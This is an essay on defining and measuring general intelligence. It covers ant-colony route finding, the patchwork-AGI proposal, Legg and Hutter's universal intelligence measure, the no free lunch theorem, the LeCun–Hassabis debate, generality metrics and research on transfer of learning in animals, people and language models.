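An ant colony is a real collection of narrow parts that does something none of them can do alone. In *Self-organized Shortcuts in the Argentine Ant* (1989), Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and Pasteels connected a nest to a food source with a bridge that split into two branches, one longer than the other. In most trials, nearly all the ants ended up using the short branch.

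Each ant left a scented chemical, a pheromone, as it walked, and at a fork it tended to take the branch that smelled more strongly. At first the ants chose more or less at random. Those that took the short branch got to the food and back sooner, so its scent built up faster. This attracted more ants, which added more scent, so no ant had to compare the two branches.

Deneubourg and colleagues (1990) described the choice with a formula in a related study with two equal branches. If A ants have already passed along one branch and B along the other, the chance that the next ant takes the first branch is about

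(20 + A)² / [(20 + A)² + (20 + B)²]

If 10 ants have taken the short branch and 5 the long one, the next ant takes the short branch with a probability of 59 per cent. If the numbers are 100 and 50, the probability is 75 per cent. A small early lead therefore tends to grow. Positive feedback ruined the thermostat with the cooler, but here it lets the colony settle on one route.

When Goss and colleagues started with only the long branch and added the short one later, the colony usually stayed on the long branch, even though the ants were following the same local rules that had led to the shorter route before. According to the formula, if 500 ants have already used the long branch and none the short one, only about one ant in 700 will try the short one, and its scent is too weak to attract many others.

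The colony isn't always so rigid. Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011) turned the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into a maze in which each route stood for a way of solving it. When they blocked off parts of the maze and opened new ones, Argentine ants could find another good route, especially if they had explored the maze before there was any food in it. Blocking a route differs from adding a shortcut because the ants can no longer use the old route.

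These results are good evidence of system-level behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole colony that belongs to no single ant. They show only one kind of competence, finding routes. A colony also raises its young and chooses a nest, so it is much less narrow than a thermostat. But its rules for following scent wouldn't help if someone offered it food for arranging pebbles by size. On the wide-competence view, we therefore have no reason to call the colony generally intelligent, however cleverly it divides up the work.

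### The patchwork hypothesis

A different set of parts might cover many more tasks. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which would be generally intelligent. Agents are programs that carry out tasks by using tools and taking actions. The paper defines AGI as a system that can do any task that humans can routinely do, so a patchwork would have to be very broad to qualify.

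Their example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A divides up the job. Agent B searches for market news and the company's filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from those documents, and Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to favour such groups, because a specialised agent is often cheaper than a very capable one. Agents could find one another through shared communication standards, and might hire one another in a market that no one runs. The change could be gradual, as agents with new skills join, or sudden, if somebody introduces a better system for dividing up tasks. In the second case, the agents might already have had every skill between them but been unable to combine them.

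The finance example shows only that a group can have an ability its members lack, which is also true of the ants. Tomašev and colleagues don't treat it as proof of generality. To recognise a patchwork AGI, they would look for a network that routinely solves problems beyond any of its members, across a sufficiently wide range of cognitive fields. They also suggest tracking how quickly new collaborations between agents produce new abilities. That speed is the right thing to measure if generality includes taking on kinds of problem that nobody planned for.

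One clear advantage of the patchwork over Kilov's archipelago is that its members can work together on a task that none of them covers. Whether this is enough depends on the task. A new kind of financial report may only require the agents to combine searching, reading and calculating in a new way. But if the task is to interpret documents in a language that no agent knows, dividing the work will not help until an agent learns the language or someone adds an agent that knows it.

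If humans have to supply the missing skills, they are part of the system that is general. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this, saying that a network which sets its own objectives and hires humans only for narrow jobs would still be a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". But learning an unfamiliar skill is not a narrow job, even if the network needs the skill only once. A network that could train its own agents for whatever came up would have a much better claim to general intelligence, although no single agent in it would be general.

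## Whether general intelligence must be able to do everything

A network of agents that trained its own members would still fail at some tasks, as every person does. If general intelligence required the ability to do everything, nothing would have it. Yet some researchers have used that standard, either to measure intelligence or to argue that human intelligence is not general.

### A score over every computable environment

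The best-known measure of this kind comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. An agent is whatever chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. In chess, for example, the actions are moves and the reward might come only with a win. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Υ is the agent's intelligence and the sum covers every environment μ that an algorithm can simulate, including those that involve chance.

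V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards can't add up to more than 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. The agent can be anything, even a person pressing buttons, and the definition doesn't depend on how it works inside.

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Chollet uses the same kind of length for solutions. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

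The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

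Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it excels in one complicated environment and does badly in the others. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, for example, a perfect record at chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the score. Legg and Hutter argue that a very crude learner would score higher. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, then takes the action that looks best nine times out of ten and acts at random otherwise.

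A slightly better learner picks up patterns that the crude one misses. In one environment, the agent is rewarded only when its action differs from its previous one. The crude learner can't discover this because its table doesn't include its previous action, but a learner that remembers the last two steps can. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for 16 times the reward of resting on that turn. A learner that adds up the next two rewards climbs, while one that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom unless it climbs by chance.

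The formula doesn't require success in every environment, and no agent could achieve that. Suppose one environment gives full reward if the agent's first action is "left" and nothing otherwise, and another does the same for "right". Every agent must fail in at least one of them some of the time. This includes AIXI, which has the highest possible score. AIXI is an ideal agent that no algorithm can run exactly. It considers every environment that might explain its observations and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

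### Why the ranking can change

Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the sum includes an environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does, so every agent, even a thermostat, scores above zero. A positive score is therefore uninformative, and the measure is useful only for comparing agents.

Comparisons depend on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine on which we measure the lengths of programs. Any universal machine can run another's programs if we give it a translator, so changing machines alters K by no more than the length of a translator. But because K is in an exponent, even a small change in K can greatly change an environment's weight. If we design a machine on which every ordinary program needs ten extra bits, the weight of every ordinary environment falls by a factor of 1,024. We can then give nearly all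 the weight to one environment of our choice.

In an example from Leike and Hutter, 99.9 per cent of the weight goes to an environment where one first action brings full reward for ever and the other brings none. An agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the other scores below 0.001. If the rewarded action is "heater off", a thermostat in a warm room outscores any agent that starts by turning the heater on, however clever it is. Leike and Hutter prove that any behaviour a program can produce, even doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes under some reference machine.

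Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. If two agents ever choose differently, some environment leads them both to that choice, then rewards the first agent forever and never rewards the second. Any ranking of agents therefore still depends on which environments we give the most weight.

Legg and Hutter knew the ranking could change, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. This is plausible, and Leike and Hutter call their rigged machines unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine, so the measure is less objective than its formula makes it look.

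### The no free lunch theorem

Chollet cited the no free lunch theorem to defend judging intelligence on human tasks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states the version for learners that sort things into two groups, which Wolpert proved in 1996. If we average over all possible problems and count only cases the learner hasn't seen, every learner is right exactly half the time. With more groups, every learner still does only as well as random guessing, so with ten groups it is wrong nine times out of ten.

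We can prove a tiny case by listing every possibility. Suppose there are three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and has to guess the label of the third.

| Labels of the three inputs | Copy the second label | Reverse the second label | Always guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
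| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Total right** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

The same holds for every other rule. The learner can see any of four pairs of labels. Each pair leaves two possible functions, one in which the third label is 0 and one in which it is 1. The rule's guess is right for one of these and wrong for the other, so the rule is right for four of the eight functions.

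Now suppose that in some world the label never changes more than once along the row, which rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Copying the second label is now right for four of the six remaining functions, always guessing 0 for three, and reversing the second label for two. Even a very weak regularity can make one rule better than the others. Copying does better here because this world excludes two functions for which it is wrong.

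The theorem therefore rules out a learner that does better than chance on average over all possible problems, weighted equally, but not one that does well wherever there is structure to find. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that the equal weighting is odd, because it would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one even after people had seen a blue sky for a thousand years. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally.

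*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that general learning only needs to assume that the environment has some structure, without specifying what kind. This is correct but incomplete, because a preference for simple structure also requires a measure of simplicity, and that measure depends on the choice of reference machine.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether even humans have general intelligence. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun had said that human intelligence is "actually quite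 specialized", which makes the term AGI "kind of a misnomer".

Hassabis thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general" and argued that, like a Turing machine, a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his position more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution made humans good at what mattered for survival and that we mistake this for generality. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He is good at chess compared with other humans, but it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They also mention echolocation, which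 some animals do well and humans can't do at a high level.

They deny confusing the two terms, because they think humans are neither universal nor able to adapt to any computable task. Even if a brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. They write that we feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots".

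Humans can learn to solve only a tiny share of all possible problems. One example is the set of rules that give a yes or no for every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs. Almost all of these rules have no description much shorter than the full list of about 10¹⁵ answers, which would take up about 140 terabytes. Nobody could learn such a rule, and nobody would want to, because it has no pattern. The no free lunch theorem implies that no learner could predict its answers from examples, so failing at such problems doesn't distinguish humans from anything else.

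Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share. But a child who learns column addition doesn't have to divide her effort among all possible sums. The argument works for tasks that have nothing in common, but most tasks people care about share some structure.

LeCun and his co-authors want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as "intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do". It should also fill gaps in what humans can do. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. This is close to what many people mean by generality, though the word "important" limits its scope. They insist the choice of words matters, because people who treat humans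 as the model of generality may aim only to imitate humans.

A blog post, *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, replies that LeCun can deny general intelligence only by counting "all possible problems across all possible universes". It defines generality as the capacity to become competent in new domains through learning and abstraction. This definition seems more useful, since no finite system could solve every possible problem.

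Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about current AI. Both said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reported that Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun did not consider current AI intelligent.

### Whether the capacity to learn anything is all-or-nothing

Hassabis's claim is about what a brain could learn, so it doesn't require a brain to be good at everything already. However, "given enough time and memory" sets no limit on either. A person with unlimited paper could carry out any algorithm by hand, but at one step a second, a billion steps would take about 32 years.

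Finding an algorithm is harder still. If a task needs a 50-bit program, a learner that tries every program of that length at a million a second could take about 36 years. For a 60-bit program, it could take about 36,000 years. A very simple machine could run this search, giving every program a little more time on each pass, and with unlimited time it would find any program whose success it could check. If the capacity to learn anything in principle were enough for general intelligence, this machine would be generally intelligent. Hassabis surely means something more practical, and any practical version of his claim needs to include how much time and memory the learner gets.

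Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, has argued that the capacity behind general intelligence is all-or-nothing. Universal computation makes this idea plausible. A device that can only do arithmetic remains limited however many arithmetic operations we add. But once it can store results, compare them and use them to choose its next step, it can run any algorithm that fits in its memory. Further improvements make it faster or larger but don't add any new kind of computation. If minds are similar, there may be a point beyond which a mind can represent any problem. Differences in intelligence beyond that point would be differences in speed and memory.

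One objection is that a threshold for computing may not be a threshold for learning. The Game of Life can run any algorithm if someone arranges its cells correctly, but it doesn't learn anything. A mind must also find the right arrangement on its own, and minds can be better or worse at this.

There are also different levels of ability below the threshold. A device with a small fixed memory can check whether a text contains an even number of brackets, but it can't check that all the brackets match when they may be nested to any depth. With a stack, a pile on which it can add or remove only the top item, it can match the brackets but still can't run every algorithm. Similarly, among Legg and Hutter's learners, the one that remembers two steps can exploit patterns that the crude one misses, and the one that also looks ahead can exploit more, but none can learn everything.

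Ruthenis's view survives these objections in a weaker form, since a series of levels can still have a highest one. But no real system has unlimited memory, so even two minds at the highest level could differ greatly in what they can learn in a lifetime. One might keep track of four interacting causes and the other of four hundred. For most purposes, this difference in degree matters more than what both could do with infinite time.

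### Everything up to a given difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) require a fully general agent to do all tasks, but only up to some level of difficulty, however low. They call the level of difficulty an agent can reach its capability, and treat it as a separate property.

They begin with a measure of difficulty h and plot ψ(h), the share of tasks at each difficulty that the agent gets right. Capability Ψ is the area under the curve:

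Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then calculate M, which is larger when the successes lie further up the scale, and use it to find the spread S:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S. If an agent succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and fails at everything beyond it, S is zero and generality is infinite. If it fails at easy tasks and succeeds at harder ones instead, S rises. A rescaled version of generality runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when success doesn't depend on difficulty.

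Suppose a test has 20 tasks, two at each of ten difficulty levels on a scale from 0 to 20. Three agents each solve ten tasks. The first solves the easier half, the second solves one task at each level, and the third solves the harder half.

| Tasks solved | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten easiest | 10 | 50 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
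| One at each level | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The ten hardest | 10 | 150 | 14.1 | 0.07 | −1 |

All three agents would score 50 per cent on an ordinary test. But the first is much easier to rely on, because if we know it can solve a task, we know it can solve every easier one. We can't tell which tasks the second will fail, even among the easiest. It may have a few special tricks, each of which works on easy and hard tasks of one kind.

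Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found agents like this when they compared 48 people with 12 simple computer systems on a test of continuing letter series such as a, d, g, j. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series of this kind, yet failed on easy ones with a different pattern. On another test, though, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

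Capability and generality can also vary independently. Among 496 people who tried to find the best routes through mazes, the correlation between the two was only 0.03. About 13 per cent had a rescaled score below zero, meaning that they tended to fail more on the easier mazes. In an experiment on memory for smells, ten rats did only slightly worse as the number of odours grew. This counts against the usual assumption that a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and fails beyond it.

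The results depend on how one defines difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues scored 419 computer classifiers that identified iris species from measurements of the flowers. When they called a flower difficult if the most similar flowers belonged to other species, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32, so more capable classifiers tended to be less general. When they measured difficulty by how many steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the correlation was 0.11.

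The choice of tasks matters even more. If a test contained only sums, and difficulty meant the number of digits, a calculator that handles numbers of up to ten digits would be perfectly general. Its curve would be a perfect step, although it can solve only one kind of problem. To measure generality in the ordinary sense, a test has to include many kinds of problem and put them all on one scale of difficulty, which is hard to do for problems as different as interpreting a poem and fixing a pump.

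Even so, the distinction helps with LeCun's examples. Carlsen's losses to computers show that humans are less capable at chess than machines, but a human who could do everything up to the difficulty humans reach in chess would still be fully general. Echolocation is better evidence against human generality, because most people would probably fail even tasks that are easy for a bat. If such tasks belong in the test, humans are not fully general, but they could still come much closer than a chess program does.

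## Whether transfer can serve as the test

Under a transfer test, a system is general to the extent that structures it acquired on some classes of problem help it with classes that neither its makers nor its training prepared it for. The tester only has to measure how much earlier learning helps with one new task. This avoids counting the kinds of problem the system can solve, which would require comparing tasks as different as interpreting a poem and fixing a pump.

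A claim of transfer therefore has three parts. First, the system must have learned something. Dennett noted that a thermostat's mechanism could also control the speed of a train, but that would be due to its design, since the thermostat has learned nothing from controlling room temperature. Second, the class of problems must be new. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs transfers nothing when it sorts a fresh batch of photographs. Third, what the system learned must be what helps it with the new problems. A student who took Latin may do well in law because she works hard, and might have done just as well without Latin.

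Transfer can distinguish learners that look identical in training. For example, neither Djordjevic's rule learner nor his memoriser made a mistake until the environment changed. Singley (1989), in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, calls the study of transfer a stringent but necessary test for any comprehensive theory of cognition.

### Measuring the saving

Suppose learners need 200 trials to master task B, while similar learners who have mastered task A need 50. Practice on A seems to have saved 150 trials, or 75 per cent. But some of that saving may come from the learners getting used to the room and the equipment. To find out, the researcher has another group practise an unrelated task before starting B.

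| Earlier practice | Trials needed for B | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| An unrelated task | 160 | 20% |
| Task A | 50 | 75% |

With these numbers, warm-up explains 40 of the 150 trials saved, and what the learners acquired on A explains the other 110. A saving can also be negative. If A had taught bad habits and the learners then took 260 trials to master B, the saving would be −30 per cent.

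The percentage leaves out the trials used to learn A. If A took 1,000 trials, someone who only wanted to master B should have skipped it. At 150 trials saved per task, it takes seven such tasks to make up for the trials used on A.

A thermostat would show no saving, since it acquires nothing. Nor would Ashby's homeostat, which doesn't store the settings it finds.

### How far a transfer reaches

A large saving is more impressive when the two tasks have little in common. In *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed nine dimensions for describing how far apart two tasks are. Three concern the content of the transfer: the kind of skill (from a fixed routine to a general principle), the change in performance the researcher looks for (such as speed or accuracy), and how much the learner has to recall unprompted. The other six concern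 the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting and the modality (such as writing or handling objects).

Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to look for a single figure for how well people transfer what they learn to distant tasks, because the studies differ in so many ways at once. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but for many key questions nobody had tested the conditions that mattered most.

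This may be why psychologists still disagree about transfer after a century of experiments. Detterman (1993) argues that significant transfer is rare and isn't an important part of the explanation of intelligence. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* contrasts his position with the view that transfer is everywhere if we know where to look.

Even a small change of content can prevent transfer. In 1980 Ericsson and colleagues described a student who had learned, through extensive practice, to remember long strings of digits by treating them as running times, such as 3591 as a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about seven. The place and purpose were the same, but he couldn't treat letters as running times.

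### Learning sets in monkeys

The psychologist Harry Harlow published a classic demonstration of transfer in 1949. He gave monkeys a long series of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which earned a reward. The monkey had to guess on the first trial, but it could learn from the result which object to choose from then on. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52 per cent of the time in the first eight problems, barely better than chance, and over 90 per cent of the time in the last 112 of the 344 problems. Harlow called this forming a learning set, or learning how to learn.

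A simple strategy, which psychologists call "win-stay, lose-shift", would produce this result. The monkey keeps choosing an object if it earned a reward and switches if it didn't. Medin rules out two less interesting explanations. The monkeys in such experiments had usually practised moving objects to get food before the problems began, so they weren't just getting used to the apparatus. The problems also didn't share a solution such as "choose the red one", because a feature that was right in one problem could be wrong in the next.

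Medin doubts that the monkeys needed any complex abstraction. He suggests they generalise from one problem to the next using feedback about whether an expected reward arrives. But what they acquired clearly helped, which is all the criterion requires.

It is less clear whether Harlow's monkeys transferred anything to a new *class* of problem, since the win-stay, lose-shift strategy solves all 344 problems. Medin reviews other studies that go a little further. Takemura gave three monkeys 168 problems in which colour mattered, then switched to shape. The monkeys began the shape problems at chance but improved faster than they had with colour. General practice may explain part of this faster learning, because the comparison is with the same monkeys' earlier performance. Wilson and Wilson found a small but reliable transfer between sight and touch.

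The variety of the training seems to matter more than the amount. Riopelle gave one group of monkeys 2,000 trials on six pairs of objects, and they then learned new problems about as well as monkeys without this training. In another experiment, he used only four objects but paired them in every possible way, so that each was right in some problems and wrong in others. After 216 of these problems, the monkeys did excellently on new objects straight away. Unlike the first group, they could not have succeeded in training by remembering a few objects and always choosing them.

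Learning sets also show that a transfer test can underestimate an animal that has trouble seeing the differences between objects. *Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019) describes how the psychologist John Warren used learning sets to compare species. A rhesus monkey reached 85 per cent on the second trial after 400 problems, while a rat reached 60 per cent after 1,800. Warren later gave up the comparison, because primates see unusually well and the other animals might have had trouble telling the objects apart. Bailey and Thomas tested rats with scented ping-pong balls instead, and put food under every ball so that the smell of food couldn't reveal the right one. On problems 16 to 30, three rats averaged 87 per cent on the second trial.

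### The radiation problem

People can fail to use something they read only minutes earlier. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to the tumour, and weak ones would harm neither. The best-known solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

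In an experiment with 142 students, some read a story before trying to solve a problem with a similar solution, and were told that the story might help. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined and a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups and sends them along different roads to arrive together. Of the students who read this story, 76 per cent found at least part of the solution, compared with 49 per cent of those who read a story about a parade, which involved a less similar problem, and 8 per cent of those who read no story.

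Students did much worse without a hint. In a later experiment, they memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall. Kilov reports that only three of the 15 students who then got no hint found the solution, and perhaps only one of them by noticing the analogy. When the fortress story appeared alone, 35 to 43 per cent succeeded without a hint. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint helped significantly.

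Pedone (2001) summarises the pattern across Gick and Holyoak's work. About 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 per cent solve it after reading a story that isn't obviously related, and roughly another 50 per cent solve it after a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that people have to notice the analogy and apply it to succeed before the hint, but only have to apply it afterwards. On Pedone's figures, most people who fail at first can apply the story but don't think to use it without a hint.

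Applying an analogy can be hard too. Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, taught students to solve one word problem and then gave them others with the same structure. In a simple problem of this kind, a band of fewer than 50 people has one person left over in rows of three, four or six, but fits exactly into rows of five. The smallest number divisible by three, four and six is 12, so the band's size is one more than a multiple of 12. That leaves 13, 25, 37 and 49, of which only 25 is divisible by five.

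Novick and Holyoak's students learned the method from a problem about plants in a garden, then tried to solve problems about a band and about packing cookies. Some received hints that removed part of the difficulty. According to Kilov, only 50 to 68 per cent succeeded even when they were given a hint showing exactly which numbers corresponded. Students given this hint still had to adapt the method to the new problem.

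People can also transfer an idea successfully and get the wrong answer. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students had to suggest their own ways of capturing the fortress before they tackled the tumour. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, ten went on to suggest spreading the rays over time, compared with three of the other 21. Spreading the rays over time doesn't work, because the healthy tissue still gets as much radiation as the tumour.

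### Whether the criterion is too strict for people

These results are a problem for the criterion because humans are our standard example of general intelligence, yet most participants failed to connect two stories in the same session. One reply is that the criterion measures degrees of transfer, so a rise from 10 to 30 per cent counts as weak transfer rather than none.

Success after a hint can also reasonably count as transfer. Gick and Holyoak told students that a story might help but never explained how the army corresponded to the rays, and the hint would have been useless to someone who hadn't read the story. But with the hint, students didn't have to work out which memory to use, as people usually must outside a laboratory. A tester should therefore report scores with and without the hint, and compare people with machines only when both get the same hints. A language model that receives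 a worked example and an instruction to use it is in much the same position as a student after the hint.

I think the best reply, which doesn't depend on hints, is that the comparison with the control group misses some of the transfer. Both groups could read, picture a body in three dimensions and reason about cause and effect. They had learned much of this long before the experiment, and they used all of it on a problem that most of them had never seen. The comparison subtracts whatever the groups share, so it measures only what one story added in a few minutes, not how much people transfer from the rest of their lives.

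### Experts and changed rules

Experts have had years to absorb the principles of their field, but they also cope badly with some changes. Kilov cites an experiment in which Sternberg and Frensch changed the rules of bridge. The more expert the players were, the harder they found it to adapt. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. In chess studies, players solved four puzzles with the same trick and were then given a fifth that had a better solution. Experts tended to repeat the trick, while weaker players found the better move.

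Surgeons' years of practice and the number of keyhole operations they had completed didn't predict how well they performed on a virtual-reality simulator designed to resemble those operations. Only earlier experience with that simulator predicted their performance.

These studies support Kilov's conclusion that expertise is mostly a stock of narrow patterns. But an expert can lose more than a novice when the rules change and still play better. An expert whose score drops from 90 to 70, for example, still outscores a novice who drops from 50 to 45. To measure how much learning time expertise saves, researchers would also have to follow both players until they mastered the new rules. A bridge champion might struggle for a week and still master them months before someone who had never played cards.

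### Letter strings and language models

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the analogy tests they tried. The tests included letter puzzles, such as what *ijk* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. Most people answer *ijl*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Critics objected that GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text containing the ordinary alphabet, and perhaps similar puzzles.

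Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore tested people and models with altered alphabets. If an alphabet begins *x, k, b, r, m* and *xkb* changes to *xkr*, then *kbr* should change to *kbm*. People still did well, but the GPT models' scores fell sharply. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar list, and that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people. If they are right, the altered alphabet, like the visual test for rats, measured a weakness that had little to do with analogy.

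Those models are now several generations old. Newer evidence suggests that models carry some structure over to new material. One sign is that Yang and colleagues found attention heads that turn words into abstract variables. Claude Opus 5 also did far better on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than CompressARC, which has no earlier training. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two systems differ in much more than their training, but it is hard to see how Opus 5 could do so well without using something it learned in training.

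It is harder to identify what transfers. Baherwani and colleagues' transplants of attention patterns suggest a way to find out. If a researcher moved one internal structure from a trained model to an earlier copy of it, and the copy then learned several unfamiliar tasks faster, we would know that this structure had caused the improvement.

### Certifying that a problem is new

Whether a problem is new to a model depends on its training data, which developers of commercial models rarely publish in full. Krakauer and colleagues note that some researchers call an ability emergent just because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. This is much weaker than showing that the problem is new, since the training text may contain thousands of examples that nobody put there on purpose. Even private puzzles can be too familiar in style, as Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's colour scheme suggests.

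Experiments on people have a milder version of this problem. One student in Gick and Holyoak's experiments solved the radiation problem and explained that he had been thinking about an advertisement in which lasers repair the filament of an expensive light bulb. The beams meet at the filament from many angles, so they don't damage the glass. He also recognised the similarity to the fortress story, so nobody can tell which analogy gave him the solution.

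Comparing groups solves part of the problem. Some students will always know something useful already, but they should be about equally common in both groups. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison with two copies of a language model. They train one on task A and the other on an unrelated task, then measure how quickly each learns task B. Both copies had the same earlier training, so any difference between them must come from the new training. This can show that A helps with B without researchers having to see the original data.

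But it doesn't show that B was new. To establish that, researchers can train a model themselves on text they have checked, or invent a problem after training has ended. For example, they can use an altered alphabet. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters, and the model can't have seen more than a tiny share of them, so the particular order is almost certainly new, although the idea of a shuffled alphabet may not be. If a model's training data is secret, we can usually show that the details of a problem are new, but not that the general kind of problem is.

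### Who decides what a problem class is

The division into problem classes depends partly on the person describing them. If a class is whatever one fixed method can solve, a single long program that both added numbers and played chess would put sums and chess in one class. The same reasoning could explain away any successful transfer, because whatever the system used on both tasks would count as one fixed method, and the two tasks would therefore belong to the same class.

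People also differ in how they group problems. *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* notes that experts tend to group them by deep structure, which novices often miss. A physicist may group a pendulum with a roller coaster because both exchange height for speed, while a beginner may see them as unrelated because one is part of a clock and the other is a fairground ride.

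We can meet this objection by listing the system's existing methods before the test and showing that none of them, left unchanged, solves the new problems. Electricity is then a new class of problem for someone who knows only Newton's formula for gravity. The inverse square law applies to both, but they must change the formula before it works for electricity. Likewise, each of Harlow's problems is new to a monkey that has only learned which object to pick in the last one, but not to a monkey that already uses win-stay, lose-shift.

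Whether a problem is novel seems to depend on the particular system and the particular time. This standard works well for monkeys and small programs, but nobody can yet list all the methods a large language model has. If the model solves a strange problem at once, it may have adapted an old method on the spot or had a suitable one from the start.

### Learners that start from scratch

A system might also cope with new problems without any transfer. CompressARC, for example, solved some ARC puzzles without learning anything from earlier ones. Or suppose one system masters every new task in ten trials, whatever it has done before, while another needs 1,000 trials from scratch and 500 after practice. Only the slow system shows a saving, of 50 per cent, but it would be unreasonable to call it more general for that reason. Testers therefore have to report the number of trials as well as the saving.

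The criterion counts only what a system acquires, and the fast system's makers built in its learning method. Defenders of the criterion therefore can't count the system's reuse of that method on every task as transfer.

Fast learning from scratch is much less plausible for complicated tasks, however. Suppose the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and each trial supplies at most eight of them. A learner that starts with none of the bits needs at least 125 trials. A learner that succeeds in ten must already have at least 920 of them, either from its makers or from earlier learning. Its makers can supply them for tasks they foresee. On a task they didn't foresee, a learner this quick almost certainly has to reuse something, and if it learned that on other tasks, a transfer test should be able to detect the reuse.

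## Whether scaffolding can make a system general

A learner can reuse knowledge stored outside itself. A cook can make a sauce from memory, from her own notes or from a borrowed cookbook, and it may taste the same. AI models now do much of their work with similar outside help, called scaffolding. When a model succeeds only with its scaffolding, it is no longer obvious what should be called general.

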